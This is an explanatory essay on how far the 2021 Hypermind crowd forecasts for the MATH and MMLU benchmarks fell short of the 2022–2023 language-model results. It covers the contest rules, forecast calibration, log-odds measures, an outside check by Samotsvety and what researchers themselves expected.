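# How far 2021 benchmark forecasts fell short of 2022–2023 language model results, and what the misses justified

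## The two tests and the 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted how well the best AI systems would do on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Two of the benchmarks were for language models, programs that can answer questions because they have learned from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. These were MATH, a set of competition-style high-school mathematics problems, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

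The forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU; the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, later cited these misses first as evidence that experts had underestimated language models. It is harder to say whether, and by how much, they should also change anyone's view of when human-level AI will arrive. That depends in part on what the tests contained, how well machines scored on them when the contest opened, and exactly what the entrants were predicting.

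### MMLU

By 2020, new language benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy for the top models. Researchers introduced GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models beat the human score within a year. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, stayed hard for about as long. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns, Steinhardt and colleagues introduced a test of knowledge that people have to study to acquire, at levels from elementary school to professional practice. They wanted to measure what a model had learned from its general reading, so they provided no large set of practice questions for training.

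Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. An easy question asks how many chromosomes a human body cell has. A hard one, from professional medicine, describes a 33-year-old man whose thyroid has been removed. The surgeon tied off several bleeding vessels during the operation, and the patient's calcium is now low. The test-taker must pick which of four vessels the surgeon damaged. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and only scores above that are informative.

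Workers without special training, whom the researchers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, averaged 34.5%, little better than guessing. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, not the result of experts taking the test. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam where they could find one (about 87% for the medical licensing questions), made what they call an educated guess for the rest, and averaged the results. The estimate therefore represents a different strong candidate in each subject. A model that scores 89.8% across all 57 subjects matches a panel of specialists on written questions, a level only an exceptional person could reach alone.

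### MATH

Where MMLU leans on knowledge, MATH is meant to isolate problem-solving. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, and set 5,000 of them aside for testing. Steinhardt was again an author. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, in five grades of difficulty. In one of the gentler ones, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could choose. (There are seven: six pairs of two colours, and one pair of yellows.)

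The model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing scores almost nothing. A program compares the answer with the correct one, allowing for harmless differences of notation such as 0.5 for 1/2. The program does not check the working, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning gets full credit, while a good argument that ends in a slip gets none.

The human scores for MATH come from a small trial in which six university students each had an hour to work through 20 problems, doing all calculation by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and four others solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. The sixth, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also solved 18, losing marks only to arithmetic slips. Accounts of the benchmark repeat the resulting range of "40% to 90%". Planned Obsolescence describes the students as computer science undergraduates, but Hendrycks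 and colleagues call them only university students, and elsewhere identify the lowest scorer as a doctoral student in computer science. The individual scores are rough because each student attempted only 20 problems. Chance in the choice of problems alone gives the 40% a standard error of about 11 points. The trial supports little more than the loose conclusion that MATH is hard for educated adults and that very strong competitors get most of it right.

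### Where machines stood in August 2021

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best eligible score publicly reported by a given date. For MATH it was 6.9%, achieved by a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained it on several million extra mathematics exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the extra exercises, scored 5.2%.

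Increasing model size seemed to help very little. Among the GPT-2 models, a fifteenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to roughly 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this figure, rightly called it impractical, and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. Anyone who read the paper before entering the contest had a good reason to forecast slow progress.

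The trend line was still weak evidence for a forecast, because it covered a gain of only 1.5 percentage points and held the training method fixed. The same paper found that better data could make up for a smaller model. With the extra exercises added to its training, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had trained on MATH without them. Another result looked discouraging at the time. When the researchers had their best model write out a full solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in later steps.

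On MMLU, three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the largest reached 43.9%. That model scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy in calculation. Accounts of the contest give different starting scores for MMLU, mostly because they use different models.

| Starting score on MMLU | What it is |
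|---|---|
| 43.9%, often rounded to 44% | The largest GPT-3, shown a few solved examples before each question ("few-shot") |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its makers trained on other question-answering datasets |
| 49.8% | The "current" best score that the forecaster Eli Lifland noted when he entered the contest |
| 53.9% | The largest GPT-3 after fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task |

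The 49.8% figure matches no model on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Lifland probably took it from the contest's question page, and it looks like UnifiedQA's 48.9% with two digits swapped. If so, the contest displayed UnifiedQA as the model to beat, which would fit its rule excluding any system trained on MMLU questions. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models partly on MMLU questions, and if they trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 the same way, its 53.9% was ineligible.

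How bold the 57.1% forecast looks depends on the starting point. Planned Obsolescence measures it from 44%, GPT-3's few-shot score, for a predicted gain of 13 points. The gain is 8 points from UnifiedQA's score and 3 from the fine-tuned GPT-3's. UnifiedQA is the fairest baseline because GPT-3's few-shot score was no longer the best eligible one by August 2021.

### The contest

Hypermind ran the contest under the name Arising Intelligence, and according to Steinhardt, the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for it. Two of the six questions covered MATH and MMLU, and two covered computer-vision benchmarks. One of these, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what happens in short videos. The other, an adversarial form of CIFAR-10, measures how often a system correctly labels small pictures that someone has altered to fool it. The last two questions concerned computing power,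 including whether the largest machine-learning experiments would take place in the United States or China. Each question had four versions, for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prizes totalled $30,000, or $5,000 per question, and rose from $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts.

A MATH result counted if the system had not trained on the test problems. Any other training was allowed, and the system could write out working before its answer. The MMLU rule was stricter and barred specific training on any part of the dataset. For both tests, the system could be private, but its score had to be reported by the deadline in a paper, a preprint or an official channel of an industry laboratory. Doubtful cases would go to Steinhardt for MATH and be decided using the public leaderboard for MMLU. These terms come from later questions on Metaculus, another forecasting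 site, that were meant to resolve identically to Hypermind's.

Entrants had to forecast both what systems could do and what laboratories would choose to announce by the end of June. A score that a company obtained in May but published in July would have counted for the following year.

Sources differ slightly on the number of entrants. Steinhardt put it at 60 to 70 when he calculated the average winnings per benchmark. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper introducing its language model Gopher, gives 73 participants for the MMLU forecast as of that September.

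Planned Obsolescence calls the entrants superforecasters, a term for generalists with a strong record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Some entrants may have had such a record, but the contest was apparently open to anyone who signed up, so "paid forecasters" is a safer term.

### What an entrant submitted

For each question and year, entrants on Hypermind gave a probability distribution rather than a single number. They drew a curve that spread 100% of the probability over the possible scores, within the limits of the site's interface.

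The median forecast is the point that divides the area under this curve in half. An entrant with a median of 13% for MATH thinks the result is as likely to be above 13% as below it.

A 90% credible interval is a range that the entrant believes has a 90% chance of containing the result. An entrant whose interval runs from 8% to 20% leaves a one-in-ten chance that the result falls outside it, usually split evenly between results below 8% and results above 20%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one result in ten fall outside such intervals, so one miss proves little, and how far outside the result fell matters a good deal.

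The percentile of a result measures that distance as the share of the forecast distribution that lay below the result. A value near 50 means the forecast was well centred, and a value near 100 means it was far too low. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that when Steinhardt forecast MATH himself a year later, the result came in at his 41st percentile, so he had put 59% of his probability on higher scores.

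Hypermind then merged the individual curves into one crowd distribution for each question and date. *Scaling Language Models* describes the crowd's MMLU figure as an average of the entrants' predictions, which leaves open how the site combined their uncertainty. The method can greatly change the width of the crowd's interval. If one forecaster's curve is centred on 10% and another's on 20%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging the heights of the curves produces two humps and a 90% interval from about 7% to 23%. Averaging the central estimates and keeping the individual spread produces one hump and an interval from about 12% to 18%. Both distributions are centred on 15%, but a result of 20% falls inside the first interval and outside the second. The crowd's central estimate is therefore a more reliable guide to what the entrants thought than the edges of its interval.

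To encourage honest forecasts, forecasting platforms typically reward entrants using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is the simplest. If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no event probability *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. If she believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Versions of the rule for whole probability distributions work on the same principle.

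A timeline, as people who study AI use the word, is also a probability distribution, but over the dates when AI might reach a stated level. That level might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, or transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. None of the six questions asked for a timeline. The entrants forecast scores and computing power at most four years ahead, and a person with almost any timeline could still forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022.

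## Setting the 2021 forecasts against the results

The results for the first two of the contest's four deadlines are settled. The last two have only minimum results, which are still useful because the best score to date cannot fall.

| Benchmark | 30 June | Crowd forecast, August 2021 | Best eligible score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MATH | 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 |
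| MATH | 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least +38.6 |
| MATH | 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +42.8 |
| MMLU | 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MMLU | 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% | +23.0 |
| MMLU | 2024 | – | at least 86.4% | – |
| MMLU | 2025 | – | above 90% | – |
| Something Something v2 | 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported the 50.3% on MATH, which came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on technical text. The 67.5% on MMLU came from DeepMind's Chinchilla. For June 2023, the Metaculus questions *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* resolved at 69.6% and 86.4%, respectively. Both scores came from versions of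 OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Scaling Language Models* reports the MMLU forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. Steinhardt's review of the first year showed the crowd's later MMLU medians only as points on a chart, so those cells are blank in the table.

In October 2025, four months after the last deadline, Metaculus still listed the MATH question as waiting for a resolution. The minimum of 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, in which Barnett (2021) asked forecasters for the best score by the start of 2025. It resolved at that figure on 1 January. Some discussions of the contest quote 97.3% instead, but that is a score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 of the test problems.

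The June 2024 result is less clear. In March 2025, Metaculus displayed an unlabeled 91.1 beside the MATH question, which could be the result for June 2024 or a forecast for June 2025. It seems more likely to be the result, since a forecast of 91.1% would have been lower than a score a system had already reached, but the table uses only the safe minimum.

### How large the misses were

Measured in percentage points, the MATH forecast was by far the worst of the four in 2022. The crowd expected a gain of 5.8 points from the starting score of 6.9%, and the actual gain was 43.4 points, or 7.5 times as much. On MMLU, the crowd expected a gain of 8.2 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and the actual gain was 18.6. The two vision forecasts were each off by less than 4 points, one too high and the other too low.

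Measuring misses in percentage points treats every part of the scale alike. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the number of problems a system solves, and going from 90% to 95% halves the number it gets wrong. Going from 50% to 55% does neither, yet all three are gains of 5 points. A gap in points also doesn't reflect how uncertain the forecasters were. A 10-point miss matters little if the forecaster gave a range of 40 points, but it is serious if the range was 8 points.

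Steinhardt looked at where each of the four June 2022 results fell in the forecast distribution. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, were outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, far into the upper tail. The vision results were inside the intervals but somewhat towards the edges.

If the crowd had been perfectly calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of at least two results falling outside their 90% intervals would have been 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5%. But the questions were not independent, because MATH and MMLU both measure language models and a good year for language models would raise both scores. If the two always missed together, the chance of both missing would be 10%. Two misses in four are therefore moderate evidence of overconfidence. The count would be the same if MATH had landed just above its interval, and Hypermind's interface also limited how wide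 entrants could make their forecast curves.

The crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with a range from about 40% to 60%. Minerva scored 50.3%, near the middle of that range, three years early. The score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, far above the range.

A forecast's error can also be measured in time, as the gap between when a score appeared and when the crowd expected it. The crowd's median MATH forecasts were 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. A straight line between them reaches Minerva's score of 50.3% in late May 2025, so Minerva was about 2.9 years ahead of the forecast.

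By June 2023 the MATH score had reached 69.6%, higher than the crowd expected even for 2025, the last year of the forecast. Measuring the lead in years therefore requires extending the forecast. At the pace the crowd expected between 2024 and 2025, the score would have reached 69.6% in the spring of 2026, which makes the lead a little under 3 years. Steinhardt remarked in 2021 that 80% by about 2028 would fit the forecasters' trend. On that slower path, the lead is 3.7 years.

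The same calculation can be done for MMLU, where the crowd expected a rise of only 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023. At that pace, the June 2022 score of 67.5% was about 1.7 years early, and the June 2023 score of 86.4% was 3.7 years early. The 2023 forecast for MMLU missed by less than half as many points as the one for MATH, yet the MMLU result was at least as many years early. This is because the slower the progress forecasters expect, the more years a given miss in points represents. If they expected no progress, any improvement would be infinitely early. Reaching a test score three years early also need not mean that anything else in AI will come three years sooner.

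Log-odds adjust for the uneven scale. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A system that scores 6.9% gets one problem right for every 13.5 it gets wrong. At the forecast score of 12.7%, it gets one right for every 6.9 wrong, and at the actual score of 50.3%, about one for every one wrong. The crowd expected the ratio to double by June 2022, but it rose almost fourteenfold.

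In logarithms the steps are:

- Starting score, 6.9%: ln(0.069/0.931) = −2.60
- Forecast for June 2022, 12.7%: −1.93, a gain of 0.67
- Result in June 2022, 50.3%: +0.01, a gain of 2.61
- Forecast for June 2023, 21%: −1.32, a gain of 1.28
- Result in June 2023, 69.6%: +0.83, a gain of 3.43

Measured this way, progress on MATH was 3.9 times the crowd's forecast for June 2022 and 2.7 times its forecast for June 2023. In percentage points, the 2022 ratio is 7.5, about twice as large, because percentage points exaggerate a climb from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

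In the next table, "gap" is the result minus the forecast in log-odds, and "ratio" is the actual gain since August 2021 divided by the forecast gain.

| Benchmark and year | Points | Years ahead | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 2022 | +37.6 | 2.9 | +1.94 | 3.9 |
| MATH 2023 | +48.6 | about 3 to 4 | +2.15 | 2.7 |
| MATH 2025 | at least +42.8 | past the end of the curve | at least +2.82 | at least 2.1 |
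| MMLU 2022 | +10.4 | about 1.7 | +0.45 | 2.3 |
| MMLU 2023 | +23.0 | about 4 to 5 | +1.30 | 3.2 |
| Something Something v2, 2022 | +2.3 | – | +0.12 | – |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, 2022 | −3.8 | – | −0.18 | – |

(The upper figure for MMLU in 2023 comes from extending the crowd's forecast in log-odds rather than in points.)

For MATH, the ratio falls over time while the gap widens, so the two measures can be used to support opposite conclusions about whether the forecasters were catching up. Looking at the second year alone helps resolve this. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the MATH score gained 0.82 in log-odds against a forecast of 0.60, which is somewhat faster than expected. Most of the MATH miss dates from the first year, whereas most of the MMLU miss dates from the second, when the score gained 1.12 against a forecast of 0.26.

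The log-odds ratio also depends heavily on which of several MMLU scores is used as the starting score. The 2022 ratio of 2.3 becomes 1.8 with GPT-3's few-shot score of 43.9%, and 4.4 with the fine-tuned GPT-3's 53.9%. The gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use a starting score. Guessing distorts the ratio less. Rescaling the MMLU scores so that 25%, the score expected from guessing, counts as zero lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 2.2.

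Near the top of the scale, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in log-odds. The difference between 94.8% and 97.3% on MATH is 0.68 in log-odds, slightly more than the entire gain the crowd expected in the first year. But it is only 25 problems in a thousand, and a few errors in the answer key could account for much of it. The 2022 and 2023 results are well below that range, so the log-odds gap is probably the best single measure for them, though it should be reported alongside dates because timelines are about when results arrive.

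### A result on the last possible day

Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt wrote that he had heard this was pure coincidence. If Google had announced it on 1 July, it would have counted for 2023, and the June 2022 result would have been the best score published by 30 June.

That score was still GPT-2's 6.9%, which Lewkowycz and colleagues list as the best previously published result on MATH. Nobody had published a better comparable score in the ten months since the contest opened. A possible exception was Drori and colleagues' test of OpenAI's davinci-002, but it used only 90 MATH problems and changed the format of the questions, so Lewkowycz and colleagues considered the results hard to compare with their own. With so few problems, chance could also move a score by several points.

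A one-day delay would have made the crowd's 12.7% forecast for MATH too optimistic, because the result would have been no progress at all.

This makes the official record look more fragile than it is, because better models existed by then. For comparison with Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public language model, on the MATH problems. It scored 19.1%. PaLM, the general-purpose Google model from which they built Minerva, scored 8.8%. Anyone with access to davinci-002 could have run the test and published the result before the deadline, but it first appeared in the Minerva paper.

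The size of the miss depends on the contest's rules as well as the date. Minerva scored 50.3% by majority voting, in which it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%. The higher figure is legitimate because the contest allowed voting, and a human competitor may also try a problem several ways before answering. But an entrant who pictured a system giving one answer to each question was forecasting something closer to the single-attempt score.

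| MATH score taken for June 2022 | Score | Points from the forecast | Years from the forecast | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva with majority voting, the official result | 50.3% | +37.6 | +2.9 | +1.94 |
| Minerva with one attempt per problem | 33.6% | +20.9 | +2.1 | +1.25 |
| davinci-002, had someone published its score | 19.1% | +6.4 | +0.8 | +0.48 |
| The best score published by 29 June | 6.9% | −5.8 | −0.9 | −0.67 |

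The davinci-002 row is perhaps the most informative. It shows what a widely available model could do without special training in mathematics, and its gap of 0.48 is close to the MMLU gap of 0.45 in the same month. The forecasters seem to have underestimated general language models by about the same moderate amount on both tests. The rest of the MATH miss came from one team's decision to work on mathematics and when it announced the results.

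The forecasts for 2023 were still far too low. A one-day delay in Minerva's release would not have changed the June 2023 result of 69.6%, because a later system had overtaken Minerva by then. That result was 48.6 points above the forecast of 21%, or 2.15 in log-odds. Even if all progress had stopped after Minerva, the 2023 result would have been 50.3%, more than twice the forecast. The 2023 figures are therefore better support for an argument based on MATH than the more famous comparison of 12.7% with 50.3%, which is partly an accident of timing.

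If anything, the contest rules lowered the 2023 score. The research that produced the 69.6% also included a method of choosing among a model's solutions that beat majority voting, by about 10 points according to Steinhardt. He excluded it because its training used data the contest did not allow.

The MMLU comparison depends much less on the date. Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, passing the 57.1% forecast for June 2022 within four months of the contest's opening. Chinchilla scored 67.5% at the end of March 2022, and the result would have been the same for any deadline in the next three months.

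The MMLU rule mattered in one way, because it counted only a single system's average over all 57 subjects. On the 19 STEM subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A system that matched Minerva on those 19 and Chinchilla on the other 38 would have averaged 74.2%, about 6.7 points more than Chinchilla. No such system existed, but the knowledge and skill needed for 74% were already split between two models in June 2022.

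### Whether a calculator counts

In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run short Python programs and use their output. The paper came too late for the June 2023 deadline. It was unclear whether the result could count for June 2024, because the contest's terms did not specify whether an eligible system could use outside software.

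When a reader suggested that the 84.3% should count, one of the people who built the dataset objected. He pointed to an early 2022 comment on Barnett's question that ruled out calculators, but conceded that Steinhardt's version might not have that restriction.

His main reason was that a computer turns many competition problems into different, easier ones. For example, to count the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a contestant working by hand has to realize she should subtract the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5, then add back the 99 multiples of 10 she subtracted twice, which leaves 400. A programmer can have the machine test all 999 numbers. On the AIME, one of the competitions behind MATH, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a script can often try each one. A high score would then mainly show that the model can set up a simple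 program.

He added that the AMC and the AIME forbid calculators and that the human volunteers had worked without them, so the human scores would no longer be a fair comparison. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws from allow them.

Those on the other side cared more about what an AI system can do than about what the test was designed to isolate. One argued that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in theory learn a calculator as part of itself. People affected by a capable AI system cannot forbid it to use software, so a score that excludes software may understate what the system can do. The dataset's author replied that the line between a model and its tools is clear enough in practice, since an exam that bans calculators does not ban mental arithmetic.

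Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. Under the contest's terms, the case for counting the 84.3% is somewhat stronger. The written rules did not exclude tools, and the restriction appeared on another question months after the August 2021 forecasts. Steinhardt, who had the final say in doubtful cases, also listed calculators among the likely ways to raise the MATH score when he made his own forecast in July 2022, and he did not suggest that they would disqualify a system. The scores without tools are a better guide to mathematical reasoning, and only they can be compared with the six students' scores.

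The choice does not affect the misses of 2022 and 2023, because both record systems worked without outside software. For June 2024, it raises the minimum from 69.6% to 84.3%, against a forecast of 31%, so the smallest possible gap grows from 1.63 to 2.48 in log-odds. By the start of 2025 the choice mattered little, because even the question that barred calculators had resolved at 94.8%.

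## Checking that the forecasts said what forecasters believed

A miss shows that people misjudged AI only if the recorded forecast was what they believed. The records look the same whether an entrant thought hard about the question, drew a curve hastily, or wanted a curve that the website would not accept. In his review of the first year's results, Steinhardt raised three worries: the prizes were small, Hypermind's interface restricted the curves, and the entrants may have lacked skill at this kind of question. Participants added that the fixed prize pool discouraged people from sharing what they knew, and that showing the current score may have held forecasts down.

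Some of these problems would make a forecast curve too narrow, and others would shift its centre. Both kinds would affect percentiles and credible intervals, but only a shift in the centre would affect the gaps of 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU.

### The limit on width

Hypermind set a maximum standard deviation on some questions. Lifland complained in 2021 that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. In his notes on the MMLU question, he wrote "Why is the max SD so low???" Another participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that a cap had "massively constrained some predictions". When Steinhardt published the 2021 forecasts, he warned that the crowd's range of 40% to 60% for MATH in June 2025 might be artificially narrow.

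To see what a cap can do, suppose two entrants agree with the crowd's medians for June 2022, but one draws bell curves with a standard deviation of 4 points and the other with 8. Both widths are invented examples, not Hypermind's actual limits.

| | Narrow curve (4 points) | Wide curve (8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 90% interval around 57.1% | 50.5% to 63.7% | 43.9% to 70.3% |
| MMLU: chance of 67.5% or more | 0.5% | 9.7% |
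| MATH: 90% interval around 12.7% | 6.1% to 19.3% | about 0% to 25.9% |
| MATH: chance of 50.3% or more | less than 1 in a billion billion | about 1 in 770,000 |

On MMLU, doubling the width of the forecast curve makes the actual result about twenty times as likely and brings it inside the 90% interval. If the second entrant had to use the narrow curve, she would look badly overconfident even though she was not. On MATH, the result is far outside the 90% intervals of both curves.

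For the result to fall at the edge of the 90% interval, the MMLU curve needs a standard deviation of only about 6.3 points, while the MATH curve needs about 23. A MATH curve that wide would put 40% of its probability below 6.9%, a score that a machine had already achieved. A sensible forecast has a hard floor at the current record and a long upper tail, and widening a bell curve cannot produce that shape.

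For MATH, the limit on a forecast's shape probably mattered more than the limit on its width. Lifland had not used the full width available on that question, but he thought he would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an entrant gives 90% of her probability to the narrow MATH curve and 10% to a second curve centred on 50%, in case some laboratory makes a serious effort at mathematics. She now gives about a 5% chance to a score of 50.3% or more, instead of practically none, but her median rises only from 12.7% to about 13.3%.

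Such restrictions can therefore make a forecast look much more certain than the forecaster was, but they do little to explain a low median and may even have raised some medians. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, another common proper rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave the actual result. If the site accepts only bell curves of a fixed width, she maximises her expected score by centring the curve on the mean of her true distribution, which a long upper tail pulls above the median. Lifland had a similar problem on one of the contest's computing questions, where he wanted a longer upper tail and a slightly lower mean but could not find a way to enter them.

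### Small prizes and a displayed score

Steinhardt divided each benchmark's prize money among the participants and got an average of about $80 per person, or $20 for each of the four yearly questions. The average for June 2022 was lower. If the six topics shared that year's $3,000 equally, each had $500, or about $8 per entrant. A good forecaster could hope to win more, but few people would spend a day studying language models for so little money.

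Low pay explains careless forecasts better than it explains low ones. Careless guesses should err in both directions unless forecasters share a shortcut, and Hypermind's site may have given them one. The participant who remembered the cap also recalled that the site plotted the current scores, and he thought this probably pulled ignorant forecasters' estimates downward. Someone in a hurry could look at 6.9% and draw a curve a little above it.

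The crowd's later MATH forecasts do not look like the work of such people. If the crowd had expected the first year's gain of 5.8 points to repeat every year, it would have forecast about 30% for June 2025. It expected the gains to grow each year and forecast 52%, more than seven times the starting score. The 2025 questions also carried the largest prizes, so entrants had the most reason to take care over them. Anchoring could still have lowered the June 2022 forecast, for which a small step up from the current score was the obvious guess. Anchoring is harder to dismiss on MMLU, where the crowd expected progress to slow after the first year.

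The fixed pool gave anyone with a good argument a reason to keep it private, because one entrant's winnings came out of another's. Lifland noticed very little discussion on the question pages, though he posted links to his own reasoning there. This incentive probably left the crowd less well informed, but it gave nobody a reason to enter a number they did not believe. An entrant who privately expected 50% on MATH would have gained by forecasting it. But with 65 entrants and a simple average, that one forecast would have raised the crowd's figure by only about 0.6 points, while a persuasive comment might have moved it much further.

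Some well-informed people may not have forecast. The participant quoted above took part in a later Hypermind round but skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Crowd forecasts therefore show what interested outsiders expected and can leave out what people inside the laboratories already know.

The contest closed at the end of September 2021, so the forecasts show what entrants believed then. Anyone following the field would have changed their mind that December, when Gopher scored above the MMLU forecast.

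### Better-paid forecasters with fewer restrictions

Professional forecasters mostly practise on geopolitical questions, such as elections and wars, and Steinhardt wondered whether their skill carried over to AI. One reason to doubt it is that long-range questions give forecasters few chances to make a prediction, check it and improve, as Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. That applies more to the 2025 forecasts than to those for June 2022, which resolved within ten months, a normal length for a question about politics. But the entrants did lack practice with benchmarks. Steinhardt later said it seemed that the forecasters Hypermind supplied either weren't very good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough, and he wondered how those at Good Judgment, a rival company, would have done.

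In 2021, people who knew more about AI and worked harder on their forecasts predicted lower scores than others did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor skill or low effort had caused the misses.

Lifland had a strong general forecasting record and an interest in AI, and he wrote out his reasoning. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about speed. He called MATH extremely challenging and doubted the crowd's forecast for 2025. His MMLU forecast was also below the crowd's, though by less. He also thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join.

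Lifland revisited these forecasts in his reply to Steinhardt's 2022 review. Steinhardt had cited Lifland's MATH forecast as evidence that the surprise was real, but the picture in the review came from a different question. Lifland posted the right one, said it was not much more flattering and called the forecast "quite poor". He thought there was a 90% chance that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with free input. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's too. Both figures are guesses about what he would have done, made after he knew the results. In hindsight, people tend to remember having been more open-minded than they were, so his admission about MATH is more convincing than his partial excuse for MMLU.

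Steinhardt also commissioned a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. He chose them for their track record and interest in AI, and paid them about $2,500, half of what Hypermind's whole crowd could win on a benchmark over four years. They entered their forecast in Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that models would beat the score of 50.3% by 2026. The Hypermind crowd thought it slightly more likely than not that models would do so by June 2025.

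Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that the score would pass 50.3% by 2026. The chance of passing it by June 2022 could not have been higher, so the result must have been at least at the 75th percentile of the group's implied forecast for that date, and probably well above it. If the group had spread its 25% evenly over the five years from mid-2021, only 5% would have fallen in the first year, and the result would have been at the 95th percentile.

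This is the best single check on the Hypermind forecasts, since it removes the cap, the poor pay and most of the doubt about expertise. Its main weakness is that it is one forecast by one group. Lifland was also a founder of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may have shared some reasoning.

A larger group made a similar mistake on another platform. In the first stage of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters put the 95th percentile of their forecast for the 2024 MATH score at only 55%. The score passed that level a year before the date they were forecasting. They had failed to allow for Minerva, whose result appeared around the time their forecasts were due. *AI forecasting two years in* notes that some may have run out of time, but takes the figure as a sign of poor intuitions about the benchmark.

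### What researchers expected

The crowd was also more optimistic than the people who had built the test. Steinhardt had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised him. He wrote in 2021 that the forecast had substantially changed his view, that a system that solved more than half of the problems would impress him, and that he was curious how the forecasters had reached their figures. He gave no number of his own, so nobody can score his expectation, but he published it before the results and it was clearly lower than the crowd's.

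One of Steinhardt's doctoral students did give a number. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, identifies its writer as Alexander Wei, a research scientist at OpenAI. Wei recalled that in 2021 Steinhardt had asked him to forecast progress in mathematics by July 2025, and that he had predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else too optimistic. He was recalling the forecast four years later, and a low number made the announcement more impressive, but he had little reason to invent a mistake of his own.

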